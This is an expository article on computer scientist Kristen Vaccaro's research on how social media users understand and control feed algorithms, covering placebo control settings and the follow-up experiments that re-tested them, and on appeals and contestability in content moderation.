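# Kristen Vaccaro: Career and Research on User Control over Algorithmic Systems

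## From engineering to doctoral research on hidden algorithms, 2005 to 2017

Kristen Vaccaro is a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how designers should build them. She studies how people understand, adjust and challenge the automated systems on social media. Some of these systems choose and order the posts in a feed, the frequently updated list users see when they open Facebook or Instagram. Others carry out content moderation, a platform's process for deciding which posts and accounts to remove or restrict.

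Vaccaro chose the subject because automated systems make more and more decisions about people. "How do we give people a sense of agency?" she asked in a UC San Diego interview, *Meet computer scientist Kristen Vaccaro and the science of social media* (2021). User agency is a person's ability to influence what a system does to them or for them, while a sense of agency is the feeling of having that ability, which can be mistaken. In a 2018 experiment on placebo settings, Vaccaro tested whether control settings (sliders, switches or menus for adjusting a system's behaviour) could make people feel in charge while changing nothing.

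### Physics, MITRE and Illinois

According to her curriculum vitae, Vaccaro studied physics at Reed College from 2005 to 2009, then spent four years as a software engineer at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research and engineering for the US government. There she worked on identity resolution, which determines whether separate records refer to the same person, and on social network analysis, which maps and measures the ties among people. She also helped design and test radar systems. From 2011, while still at MITRE, she took graduate courses in computational social science at George Mason University without enrolling for a degree. Those courses and her work on network analysis are the clearest links between her engineering job and her later research on Facebook.

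In 2013 she began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Her adviser was Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist with an MIT doctorate in media arts and sciences. Karahalios had founded the university's Center for People and Infrastructures in 2011, according to the university's profile *Karrie Karahalios*. She worked closely with Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, and Kevin Hamilton, an artist on the Illinois faculty. Motahhare Eslami, a doctoral student in computer science, led several of the group's best-known studies.

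Before Vaccaro joined the collaboration, Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Cedric Langbort had presented a 2013 paper on algorithms and their governance and a 2014 paper on how outsiders could audit an internet platform for discrimination. Vaccaro's first paper as lead author, written with the same four people for a 2015 workshop, dealt with compliance with platforms' terms of service, a practical problem in such research. She was also a teaching assistant for a course on ethics in technology during her first year.

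### What Facebook users did not know

Auditing is a way to find out what an algorithm does, but Eslami studied the more basic question of whether the people affected by one knew it existed. In September 2014 an average of 864 million people a day used Facebook, whose News Feed showed each of them only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues published the results as *“I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]”* (2015). Vaccaro was the third of eight authors.

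The team recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas for gender, age, race and socioeconomic status to roughly match the US population. Twenty-one were students, faculty or staff at the university, and the other 19 included homemakers, servers and delivery workers. All but one used Facebook at least once a day. An interviewer asked each participant whether a public story that an imaginary friend, "Sarah", had shared with all her friends would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five said it would, because they believed that everything did. They assumed that if they missed a friend's story, they had scrolled past it or visited too rarely.

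Participants then logged in to FeedVis, a Facebook application the researchers had written. It collected the stories in the participant's News Feed and every story the participant could have seen by visiting each friend's page. The difference between the two collections was what the algorithm had hidden. One screen set them side by side, with the shown stories on a blue background and the hidden ones on white. Another sorted friends into "rarely shown" (at most 10% of their stories appeared), "sometimes shown" (about half) and "mostly shown" (at least 90%). Two further screens let participants move friends and stories to where they thought each belonged. Facebook limited how fast outside applications could fetch data, so FeedVis covered at most a week of posts, and less for people with many friends.

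The 15 people who already knew about the filter opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others, though individual figures varied very widely. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were among the 15. Several of them said they had realized there was a filter from Facebook's statistics for page managers, which showed that some posts reached more people than others. The two groups did not differ noticeably in years of membership, number of friends or share of stories hidden. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people do not learn that a feed is filtered just by looking at it.

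Control settings are a less convincing part of that account. All 15 participants who knew that an algorithm selected their feed had used at least one setting to adjust it, but so had 19 of the 25 who did not know. The paper's table of statistics also makes the link between settings and awareness look stronger than it was, because it swaps two chi-square values. The counts in the text give 4.23 for settings and 14.14 for managing a page, which makes managing a page a much better predictor of awareness.

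Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at the length of the unfiltered column in FeedVis, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that these friends did not post, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a certain friend's posts and had taken this as a sign that they were not close. Eslami and colleagues wrote that, in the extreme case, a developer at Facebook adjusts a parameter and "someone somewhere wrongly starts to believe themselves to be unloved".

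Nineteen of the 40 participants, some of whom had already known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry at what it had hidden, especially when the missing posts came from family and close friends. As they read on, they found that much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and likes between other people, and by the end of the session 21 participants had come to appreciate the algorithm. Participants accepted Facebook's judgement of posts much more readily than its judgement of people. When they could re-sort a sample of stories, they moved only 17% of them on average, but they moved 43% of their friends.

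Two to six months later the team e-mailed everyone, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one said they now tried to influence what Facebook showed them. Thirteen had started using its feed settings, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by being choosier about what they liked. One participant, the woman whose remark had supplied the paper's title, had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to.

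Eslami and colleagues reported that awareness of the algorithm had strengthened people's feelings of control. That is a reasonable reading of the e-mails, but the evidence is thin because a quarter of the sample did not reply, there was no control group, and all the behaviour was self-reported. The paper mostly acknowledges these limits. No one checked whether the feeds of those 21 people had changed in the way they wanted.

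The paper won a best paper award at CHI 2015, a leading HCI conference that accepted 23% of submissions that year. A University of Illinois research programme paid for part of the work. The study depended on Facebook's data, which the researchers obtained through the company's interface for outside developers.

### Liking a post, then hiding it

The researchers had asked participants to think aloud while exploring FeedVis, and many came up with explanations of how the algorithm worked. The 2015 paper left these explanations for later, and Eslami, Karahalios, Sandvig and colleagues examined them in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), with Vaccaro as fourth of seven authors. The 2016 paper also draws on interviews with 40 Facebook users and on FeedVis, so it is better read as the second half of one project than as a replication.

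The paper studies folk theories, users' informal explanations of how an algorithm works, which guide what users do whether or not the explanations are true. The title refers to the habit of one participant, who usually hid a post right after liking it: "I like it but I don't necessarily want to know all about it". The habit rests on a theory that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you get. On that theory, a like pleases the friend but also leads the algorithm to show more posts like it, so the user hides the post to prevent this without taking back the like.

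The researchers counted ten such theories, and the news site Quartz listed them all in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. The Personal Engagement Theory was behind the like-then-hide habit. According to the Global Popularity Theory, a story spread as more people liked it and commented on it. Users who held the Format Theory believed that plain text reached more people than photos or video, while those who held the Control Panel Theory believed that their own settings and past hiding shaped the feed. According to the Randomness Theory, Facebook showed an arbitrary fraction of a friend's posts. Believers in the Eye of Providence Theory thought the company could perceive nearly everything about its users, including their politics.

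When the researchers gave participants tasks that required changing their feeds, they used only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of any way to do it. One participant, asked how she would get Facebook to show her a cousin's story, said she would gladly follow instructions if Facebook gave her any.

Nobody outside Facebook can say whether liking and hiding works, as UC San Diego noted in the 2021 interview, because an outsider cannot change one copy of a person's feed and leave an identical copy alone for comparison. The study therefore shows that people made plans based on their theories, but not that the plans succeeded. A false theory can still be useful. The paper cites a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton, in which some people treated the dial as a valve that lets out more heat the further it is turned.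 A thermostat actually switches the heating on and off to hold a set temperature, but people who believed the valve theory sometimes used less energy than those with the more accurate theory.

The more practical finding for designers was that participants could quickly develop theories when FeedVis showed them "seams", the paper's term for visible hints about what an automated system is doing. The paper acknowledges that seams may make an interface more complex. Vaccaro was still arguing for them in 2021, when she compared a "seamful" design to a car that rattles, so that the driver knows something is wrong and can react. She also suggested that platforms could build their settings around how people already think about a feed.

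The group also studied the same concerns on rating and reviewing sites. The bibliography dblp lists two studies with Eslami as first author and Vaccaro as second. A 2017 paper covers biased algorithms in rating platforms and how users behave around them, and a 2019 paper covers what users of online reviewing platforms think of algorithmic opacity and transparency. The algorithms in both studies handle the public's judgements, whereas News Feed handled posts from friends.

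### Adobe and the fashion papers

Vaccaro also researched clothing during these years. As an intern at Adobe Research in 2015, she modelled compatibility in fashion and investigated whether a third item could "make or break" an outfit. The third item matters because a jacket and shoes may each suit the trousers but look terrible together.

The internship is the only industry post on her curriculum vitae from her doctoral years. She wrote her fashion papers as part of her university work, with Ranjitha Kumar, a computer scientist who led a research group on data-driven design, and Illinois undergraduates whom Vaccaro mentored. Karahalios also co-wrote the first, *The Elements of Fashion Style* (2016).

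That paper sought to translate between the way people describe what they want to wear, by occasion or mood, and the way shops describe clothes, by colour, material and cut. *Fashion Meets Computer Vision* (2020), a survey of the field, gives "valentines day" as an example of the first and "red cardigan" as an example of the second. Vaccaro and her co-authors used a polylingual topic model, a technique from language processing, to learn from data how the two vocabularies correspond. An ordinary topic model looks for hidden themes, each a set of words that tend to appear together. The polylingual version handles texts on the same subject in different languages, and it assumes that matching texts share the same mix of themes, though each language has its own words for them.

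The fashion model treats style words and design elements as the two languages. Each theme *k* then has one list of probabilities for style words and another for elements. Given a style request *s*, the model can estimate which themes the request involves and score any element *e* by adding up over the themes:

P(e | s) = Σₖ P(e | k) · P(k | s)

A red cardigan scores well for Valentine's Day if the two share themes, without anyone having to write a rule that connects them.

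Vaccaro and Kumar followed this with a 2017 workshop paper on an engine for experiments with fashion systems, and then asked where such technology would be most useful. For *Designing the Future of Personal Fashion* (2018), Vaccaro, Kumar and two students interviewed five personal stylists about the problems they solve and how they work with clients in person. A separate study examined how the experience of being styled carries over online. Five interviews can reveal kinds of problems but are too few to show how common each one is.

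Trust was one of the problems Kumar's group worked on. In an archive of undergraduate research kept by the Computing Research Association (CRA), a student on the project described an attempt to generate an explanation for each recommendation because users often wonder why a particular dress would look good on them.

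## Do control settings satisfy users even when they do not work? 2018 to 2025

By the end of the Facebook studies, many participants were trying to influence their feeds, but nobody knew whether they were succeeding. Platforms rarely explain exactly what their settings do. To study this problem, Vaccaro gave people a control that did not work and measured how satisfied they were with the feed. A placebo control like this does not have its stated effect but may still change how users feel about the system.

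### A slider that shuffled the feed

Vaccaro and her co-authors built a system that displayed a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". In one version the slider filtered the posts by popularity, and in the other, a placebo, it returned random posts. They used the system in an interview study and an online study, and reported both in *The illusion of control* (2018). The participants were a convenience sample of Twitter users who tried the feed under more than one condition. They were more satisfied when a slider was present, whether or not it worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

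People also often held themselves responsible when the feed wasn't what they expected, whether the slider worked or was random. They easily found reasons why a post that looked wrong for the setting belonged there. A company that relied on complaints to find broken settings might therefore never learn about this one.

Vaccaro and her co-authors also studied how people controlled their own social media feeds, and found that using the existing settings had little effect on satisfaction. People improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. This result fits less well with the placebo explanation, since even a fake slider had pleased people in the experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the slider was visible next to the feed, whereas platforms often put their settings deep in menus.

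Later work mainly cited the placebo result. In her doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), Vaccaro wrote that control settings improve satisfaction "whether or not they are functioning". *The Illusion of Performance* (2024), a paper on whether false claims about a screen's refresh rate affect its users, listed the finding among known placebo effects in computing.

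### Looking for the settings on Facebook

Silas Hsu, a doctoral student of Karahalios, led *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020), a study of how people find and use the settings that platforms offer. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues first catalogued 481 settings on major social media and search sites in September and October 2018. The paper gives the number of sites as 11 in one place and nine in another, and it names nine. Facebook had the most settings (120) and Instagram had the fewest (20).

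The researchers then showed people online a list of 35 possible Facebook settings and asked which ones existed. Twenty-four were real and 11 were not. The 75 people who gave usable answers got 23 right on average, which sounds respectable until one notices that a person who answered "it exists" every time would have got 24. Hsu and his co-authors therefore scored each person with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for answering everything the same way:

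MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN are the numbers of real and invented settings that a person identified correctly, FP is the number of invented settings they believed in, and FN is the number of real ones they did not believe in. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0. The average was 0.285, and 38 of the 75 people did not score significantly better than chance. Some of those 38 probably knew something, because with only 35 questions a person needs a score of roughly 0.3 to be distinguished from a guesser by a standard statistical test. Many participants did not believe that Facebook had settings for personalized advertising, though it did. People who spent more time on Facebook, or had worked in a job that involved it, were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

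In the second half of the study, 36 people from around Champaign-Urbana and St. Louis logged in to their own Facebook accounts and tried to find six settings, with one to three minutes for each. The tasks ranged from turning off message sounds to permanently deleting the account. Everyone struggled with at least one, though often this meant only a few wasted clicks in the wrong menu. Several people, for example, looked for birthday notifications under "Events". Ten people who were supposed to delete their account chose to deactivate it, which is temporary, and eight of them thought this was permanent deletion.

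An interviewer then took participants through Facebook's feed settings one at a time and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Thirty-three of the 35 who completed this part (94%) changed at least one setting. They did so when prompted, which is not how people normally use Facebook. Still, all 35 already had at least one non-default setting, and 86% had unfollowed someone, including one participant who was surprised to find their own mother on the unfollow list.

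Participants did not always understand the settings they wanted to use. Eight held the mistaken folk theory that turning off ad personalization or removing advertisers and ad topics would reduce the number of ads they saw. Others expected the controls to do nothing. One said, "I bet that I would still somehow get targeted ads". Hsu and colleagues recommended a search function for settings, several routes to each setting, and short explanations. One of Facebook's explanations was more than 150 words long.

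### The re-test

The 2018 experiment showed that people liked having the slider, but not why. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues set out to explain the effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). The other three authors, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, were testing their own earlier result.

They bought space in a survey of a random sample of American adults, which ran in the spring of 2023. After discarding people who had seen an earlier version of the slider and people who had answered carelessly, they had 762 participants. Each chose up to six topics, such as sports or news, and browsed a feed of matching tweets for 60 seconds. Chance decided which of five versions they saw:

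- 66 people had a chronological feed with no setting.
- 66 people had a randomly ordered feed with no setting.
- 254 people had a chronological feed with a working popularity slider.
- 226 people had a chronological feed with a placebo slider, which shuffled the feed and cut it into seven equal parts, one for each position of the slider.
- 150 people had a chronological feed with a button that swapped the first two threads and did nothing else.

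Both sliders were off by default, so people who ignored them saw the same chronological order as people without a slider. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with the feed and how in control they had felt.

The design let the researchers compare four explanations for the 2018 result, because each predicted a different pattern.

| Explanation | Why a slider might please people | What should happen | Main experiment |
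|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | They expect it to improve the feed, and judge the feed accordingly | People who use either slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied | Slightly higher ratings among people who used a slider |
| Clicking | They have learned to associate clicking with a good result | Clicking anything, even the swap button, raises satisfaction without raising feelings of control | No meaningful gain |
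| Sovereignty | They like having the option of control | People with a slider feel more in control and more satisfied even if they never touch it | No meaningful gain |
| Randomness | Shuffling turns up more varied or surprising posts | A random feed beats a chronological one with no slider involved | No meaningful gain |

The re-test found hardly any effect on satisfaction. The largest difference between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points when Hsu and colleagues converted it to the seven-point scale used in 2018. They estimated a 96% probability that the difference was below 0.45 points, and it could plausibly have been zero. It was between the group with the working slider and the group with a random feed and no setting, so the placebo slider's advantage over no slider was even smaller. The re-test therefore cast as much doubt on the benefit of a working popularity slider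 as on that of a placebo.

Part of the explanation is that most people left the controls alone. Only 32% of those with the working slider used it, and 28% of those with the placebo. If a slider does nothing for people who ignore it, the average gain in a group is

average gain = share who use the slider × gain among those who use it

With 30% using the slider, an average gain of 0.13 points would mean about 0.43 points per user. A one-point gain among users would have raised the group average by only 0.3, which is still within the range the researchers considered plausible. The group averages alone therefore cannot rule out an effect as large as the one in 2018 among people who moved the slider.

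However, comparing users with non-users makes such an effect look unlikely. The researchers estimated that using the placebo slider raised a person's chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the resulting effect on satisfaction was about as small. It is also hard to call a control satisfying when seven in ten people don't use it. Hsu's (2024) dissertation, *Building better settings for online content curation*, which covers this line of work, found that users do not want direct control over everything.

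### Why was the effect so much smaller?

The re-test differed from the original in several ways, any of which might have weakened the effect. Most participants were not looking at their own Twitter feeds, each saw only one version, and the slider came with an explanation and an off switch. In July 2023, the researchers ran two further experiments that were closer to the 2018 study. They recruited regular Twitter users, let some of them try three versions in turn, and gave others a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". Twitter had by then sharply cut the data it let outsiders collect, which kept the number of participants small. The follow-up data covered 123 people, including some from the main survey who had used their own feeds.

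More than 60% of people used the sliders in the follow-up, so a large gain among them would have been easier to detect in the averages. Satisfaction was the same with the working slider as with no slider, and the plausible range for the difference extended up to 0.43 points. If the people who used the working slider had each gained a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.64, which is above that range. The order in which people saw the versions also made no difference. The follow-up is weaker evidence about the placebo slider, which accounted for only 40 of the 177 browsing sessions.

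People with a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, as the sovereignty explanation predicts, but they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that participants understood "control" in two ways. People who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. Answers to the two survey questions about control were also only weakly correlated (0.36) in the main experiment.

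The best remaining explanation for the gap is a difference in feed design rather than psychology. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so participants who never moved the slider saw only ten tweets. Moving it brought up new ones, even when they were selected at random. In the re-test, people could scroll for the full 60 seconds, so they didn't need a slider to find more to read. If that difference explains the gap, the 2018 slider was not really a placebo, because it let people load more posts even though it was a bad popularity filter. Hsu and his co-authors raise this possibility but did not test it. A ten-post feed with a plain button for loading ten more would be a fairly simple test.

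The researchers' evidence for their preferred explanation, expectations, is weaker than their evidence against the other three. It is indirect because they deliberately did not measure what participants expected, since asking people about their expectations can change them. Participants also chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for how much control people generally feel they have over their lives, for signs of how good the feed was to begin with, and for familiarity with social media. But people who were enjoying themselves might still have been more inclined both to play with the slider and to give high ratings. Hsu's dissertation says the work demonstrated that expectations increased satisfaction. The 2025 paper's conclusion calls them "a promising explanation", which is closer to what the data support.

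### Does choosing make people feel in control?

An older finding in psychology had a similar problem. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported that people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who were given one, and textbooks long took this to mean that choice creates an illusion of control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons tested this idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found almost no evidence for it (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, 2021). In one lottery, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who got random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. When people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, both groups bet 21 cents on average. *Click’n’Roll*, an economics experiment in which some participants could take control of how a gamble played out, also found no evidence of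 the illusion.

In the closest of the 17 to a social media feed, participants either chose one of four identical-looking chocolates or received one at random. They believed the flavours might differ, but all four were plain dark chocolate. After eating, those who chose rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9, against 7.00 for the others, a difference easily explained by chance.

These results agree with the re-test's finding that neither clicking nor having the option of control raises satisfaction much. They are weaker evidence about expectations, because a lottery like Langer's only offers a choice among equal options. A placebo slider also carries a false promise of control, and people could respond to that promise even if they don't care about having a choice.

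Klusowski and colleagues also explained why choice sometimes appears to create an illusion. If some people already believe that the middle ticket is lucky, they will take it when they can choose and report good odds. When tickets are handed out at random, most of these people will get a different one and report worse odds. The choosers are more confident only because they could act on a belief they already held. The same thing could have happened with the slider. People who already thought that popular tweets were better, or that settings generally work, would be the most likely to use it, so comparing them with everyone else would make the slider's effect look larger than it was. An experiment that changed people's opinion of popular content before they saw the slider, as Hsu and his co-authors suggest, would avoid this problem.

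### Do real controls work?

The placebo effect is small, which weakens the already poor case for fake settings. Hsu and colleagues think such settings are rarely ethical on social media, partly because many people get their news there and a false popularity filter would mislead them about what they are reading. They allow for rare exceptions, such as a platform that ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. Most settings on real platforms are not known to be fake, but they are hard to check without an identical copy of the feed for comparison.

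Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, made something close to such copies on TikTok, using automated accounts. They recorded what one account had watched and replayed the record to TikTok's servers from new accounts. TikTok then treated these clones much like the original, and the researchers could make each clone behave differently. In a test with cooking videos, the feed was 30.5% cooking for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that swiped past them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested", which is about what an account with no history would see. ChatGPT sorted the videos by topic and missed about a fifth of the cooking ones in a check against human labels, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher.

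TikTok's button therefore works, but not reliably. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it worked better than simply swiping in ten and made no clear difference in five. It is also hard to find, since users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu, and Hsu's Facebook participants would probably have missed it.

The unwanted videos could also come back after an account stopped pressing the button and started watching them again. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an article from the researchers' university, made the problem sound worse than the experiment showed by warning that topics may reappear within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. An algorithm that treats watching as renewed interest is arguably working as it should, but for someone trying to stay away from betting or diet videos, a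 weak moment may be exactly when the earlier request ought to count. Accounts that had used the button relapsed less often than accounts that had only swiped, which relapsed in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs.

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures users, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok's "Not Interested" button usually did reduce unwanted videos, so a case against TikTok would have to rest on how unreliable the button is or on how long users can reasonably expect its effect to last.

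## Appeals and contestability in content moderation, 2017 to 2021

Feed settings don't help users whose accounts have been suspended. Facebook once required people to use the name on their credit card, driver's license or student ID, and its software systematically suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but Facebook left the software unchanged and revised the process only after users went to the press.

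Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, opened with this case because the individual appeals did nothing about the cause of the suspensions. An appeal is a request to review one decision after it has been made, whereas contestability is a property of a system's design. The paper took its definition from research on software that predicts which documents lawyers should share before a trial: "mechanisms for users to understand, construct, shape and challenge model predictions". These mechanisms are "in band", or part of the system itself, while an appeal may go through a separate channel and leave the rule unchanged.

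For Brown Eyes, the difference would have looked something like this:

| Mechanism | What it offers | What it would have meant for Brown Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The reason for a decision | Facebook tells him that its software took his surname for a fake |
| Appeal | A review of one decision | He gets his account and name back |
| Control setting | A way to adjust what the system does for one user | Nothing, since feed settings don't affect suspensions |
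| Contestability | A say in how the system decides | He and other Native American users help change how Facebook checks names |

These mechanisms depend on one another, since an appeal is of little use to people who don't know what they are appealing against. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a Houston school district that used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts as a result. The company behind the system would not release its source code or method. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully challenge a decision without that information.

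Researchers also disagree about what "contestability" covers. Lyons and her co-authors reserve the term for experts who explore and correct a system as they work with it, and use "contestation" for appeals by the people a decision affects. Vaccaro's 2021 study instead examined how everyday users could have a say in the system. Alfrink and co-authors extend contestability to a system's whole life, including design and development. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), a workshop proposal, extends it further to all the companies and activities involved in producing an AI system, and cites Vaccaro's study as work on a single domain.

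### Courts, credit scores and insurance claims

Vaccaro's first work on the subject looked at places where people already challenge decisions. In December 2017, she and Karahalios contributed the paper *Algorithmic Appeals*, listed on her curriculum vitae, to a workshop on trustworthy algorithmic decision-making. The National Science Foundation and Michigan State University ran the two-day workshop, and participants wrote two-page papers for it, according to Joho the Blog's *Workshop* (2017).

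Vaccaro and Karahalios examined the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims to learn how people can seek a review in each and what difficulties appeals against algorithms were likely to face. They argued that people need to understand a decision to contest it, but also need a system that supports appeals. Much research at the time focused on helping people understand decisions, by trying to make algorithms explainable.

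Lyons and colleagues later did a similar exercise with Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions about matters such as visas and welfare. Their comparison raised difficult questions for designers, such as whether an algorithm reviewing an appeal against its own decision would simply decide the same way again. They also warned that reviewing individual cases may not reveal a bias that runs through the whole system, and suggested third-party audits to detect it. Facebook's treatment of Native American names is an example of such a bias, although the pattern was obvious to the people it affected.

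In November 2019 Vaccaro, Karahalios, Daniel Kluttz, Deirdre Mulligan and Tad Hirsch ran a one-day workshop on contestability in Austin, Texas, at CSCW, a conference on cooperative work and social computing. In *Shaping Our Tools* (2019), Kluttz and Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Nitin Kohli had argued that contestability had advantages over transparency and explanation for professionals who work with algorithms. The workshop had a broader scope and, according to CSCW's *Workshops* (2019), would address when and how lay users, experts and regulators should be able to contest decisions, drawing on practice in health, law and insurance.

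The organisers expected contestability to help reveal the values embedded in a system and make its decisions more legitimate to the people affected. They also named obstacles in their abstract, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (2019). A company may want to keep its methods secret, and people who learn how a system decides may game it. The second problem is especially serious in content moderation, where a detailed account of what triggers a removal also shows spammers how to avoid one.

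### An experiment with appeals

Facebook announced in April 2018 that it would let users appeal when it removed their photos, videos or written posts, as *Facebook unveils appeal process for when it removes posts* (2018) reported. Other platforms already had appeals, and users were often unhappy with them. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some who appealed never got a reply, and some who did not appeal hadn't known how or had assumed nobody would answer.

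Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested whether a better form of appeal could improve users' experience of content moderation. In a large online experiment, they showed people hypothetical cases in which a social media platform had made a moderation decision against the user, and compared several appeal designs with a baseline that offered no appeal. They measured how people perceived the decisions' fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, and their feelings of control (FACT).

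None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions compared with having no appeal, a result the researchers called surprising. Redesigning the appeal form may therefore not make moderation more acceptable.

People's written appeals suggest one reason. They contested the decision, defended their behaviour and supplied missing context, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Many asked for a human to review the case. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision can do little about an objection to moderation itself.

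Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that nothing participants in the experiment wrote could change the outcome, which stayed unfavourable. Like the placebo slider of 2018, these appeals appeared to give people influence but gave them none. The result therefore applies to appeals that fail, and offers little evidence about how people feel when they win.

Winning an appeal probably matters a great deal to users. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users moderation decisions and attributed them to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Whether people agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it. If the same holds for appeals, no form of appeal will do much to console users who lose.

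Perceived fairness is only one test of an appeals process. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who work in content moderation, lists finding and correcting mistakes as the first purpose of appeals and giving users a voice as a later one. How fair a process seems to users may not reflect how many mistakes it corrects. Vaccaro's experiment did not measure error correction. To measure it, researchers would need to independently judge a set of decisions right or wrong, then count how many of each kind the appeals reversed.

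Studies of real appeals give reason to doubt that platforms would do well on such a test. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are examined the experiences of people who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. She found loopholes in the automated appeals that made discrimination and fraud possible.

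### What would users build?

Since better appeals had not helped, Vaccaro, Ziang Xiao, Hamilton and Karahalios asked users to come up with alternatives through participatory design, a method in which the people affected by a system help design it. They recruited from three communities that had experienced trouble with content moderation: Black, Indigenous and other people of color (BIPOC), LGBTQ+ people, and artists.

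The team received 96 replies to a recruitment survey. They excluded 33 people who did not report belonging to any of the three communities, and lost another 30 who could not find a time or did not turn up. The remaining 33 took part in nine workshops, three for each community, over two weeks in mid-June 2020. Each lasted two hours and had two to six participants. Because of the pandemic, the groups met on Zoom and used a shared online whiteboard, which a few people could not learn to use in time. In one workshop with poor connections, participants began calling each other by the ID numbers on the screen.

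Each group discussed a real case from the news. The BIPOC groups discussed Francie Latour, who wrote on Facebook about a man who had shouted a racist slur at her two young sons. She quoted his words, and Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes. The LGBTQ+ groups discussed Nyx Serafino, a gender-fluid sex worker who had found a community on Tumblr before the site began removing adult content. The artists discussed a painter whose Instagram account was suspended after she shared a catalog page showing one of her explicit works.

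Participants first made a report card for the platform, choosing the subjects themselves. They then listed the pros and cons of the existing appeals system and three alternatives: a structured form, a community forum and a professional agent who argues on the user's behalf. Next, they designed a "magical mug" that could help the person in the case in any way the participants chose. Finally, they designed a system of any kind that might help a community influence moderation.

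Twenty of the 33 participants put a value related to inclusivity on their report cards, and 19 put one related to competence, such as accuracy or consistency. Communication came next with 14, ten of whom named transparency, followed by equality (10), security (9), compassion and fun (7 each), and freedom and social benefit (5 each). The case studies probably led more participants to choose inclusivity, as the researchers acknowledge. A sheet of more than 100 suggested values may also have influenced the answers.

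Several participants wanted users to be represented in decisions about what a platform allows. One proposed "jury duty", in which randomly chosen users would vote on whether a type of post belonged on Facebook. Others preferred an elected board that would set standards and hear disputes, or vetted "super users" who could tell a real violation from a mistake by the algorithm. The main practical argument was that moderators need to know the culture they are judging. The workshops took place during the Black Lives Matter protests, and one participant said most people would not have known about George Floyd if platforms had censored the violent videos.

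The participants also found serious problems with their own idea. A majority vote could silence the minorities it was meant to help, and extremists might be the most eager to volunteer. They disagreed about whether people outside a community could ever judge its posts. Another difficulty is that participants in an experiment by Pan and her co-authors considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of users.

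**Communication.** Some designs helped users argue their case, for instance by telling them what information the platform would consider. One artist suggested that the painter could submit evidence that others found her work inspiring or educational, while Instagram would have to show whom the work had harmed. Other designs let users talk to a human moderator by phone or video. One participant wanted users to bypass the moderators by pouring their worries into the magical mug, which would make the worries appear in the mugs of Instagram's executives at their next board meeting.

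Participants wanted more compassion in moderation. They asked for moderators with more emotional intelligence, acknowledgement of the harm that mistakes cause, links to counseling, and help from family or community after a removal. One artist was in shock for two or three days after his account was suspended. Another participant doubted that any of this would happen while platforms were run for profit.

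Vaccaro and colleagues found compassion to be the most common theme in the designs and perhaps the most surprising, though the mug exercise invited comforting designs by asking people to help someone through a bad experience. Only seven people had put compassion or something like it on their report cards. Compassion also has the weakest connection to contestability, because a kinder message gives the user no influence over the decision. Many of the communication proposals are really improvements to appeals. The proposals for representation come closest to the paper's definition of contestability, because they would let users change the rules, and they would have been the most useful to Brown Eyes.

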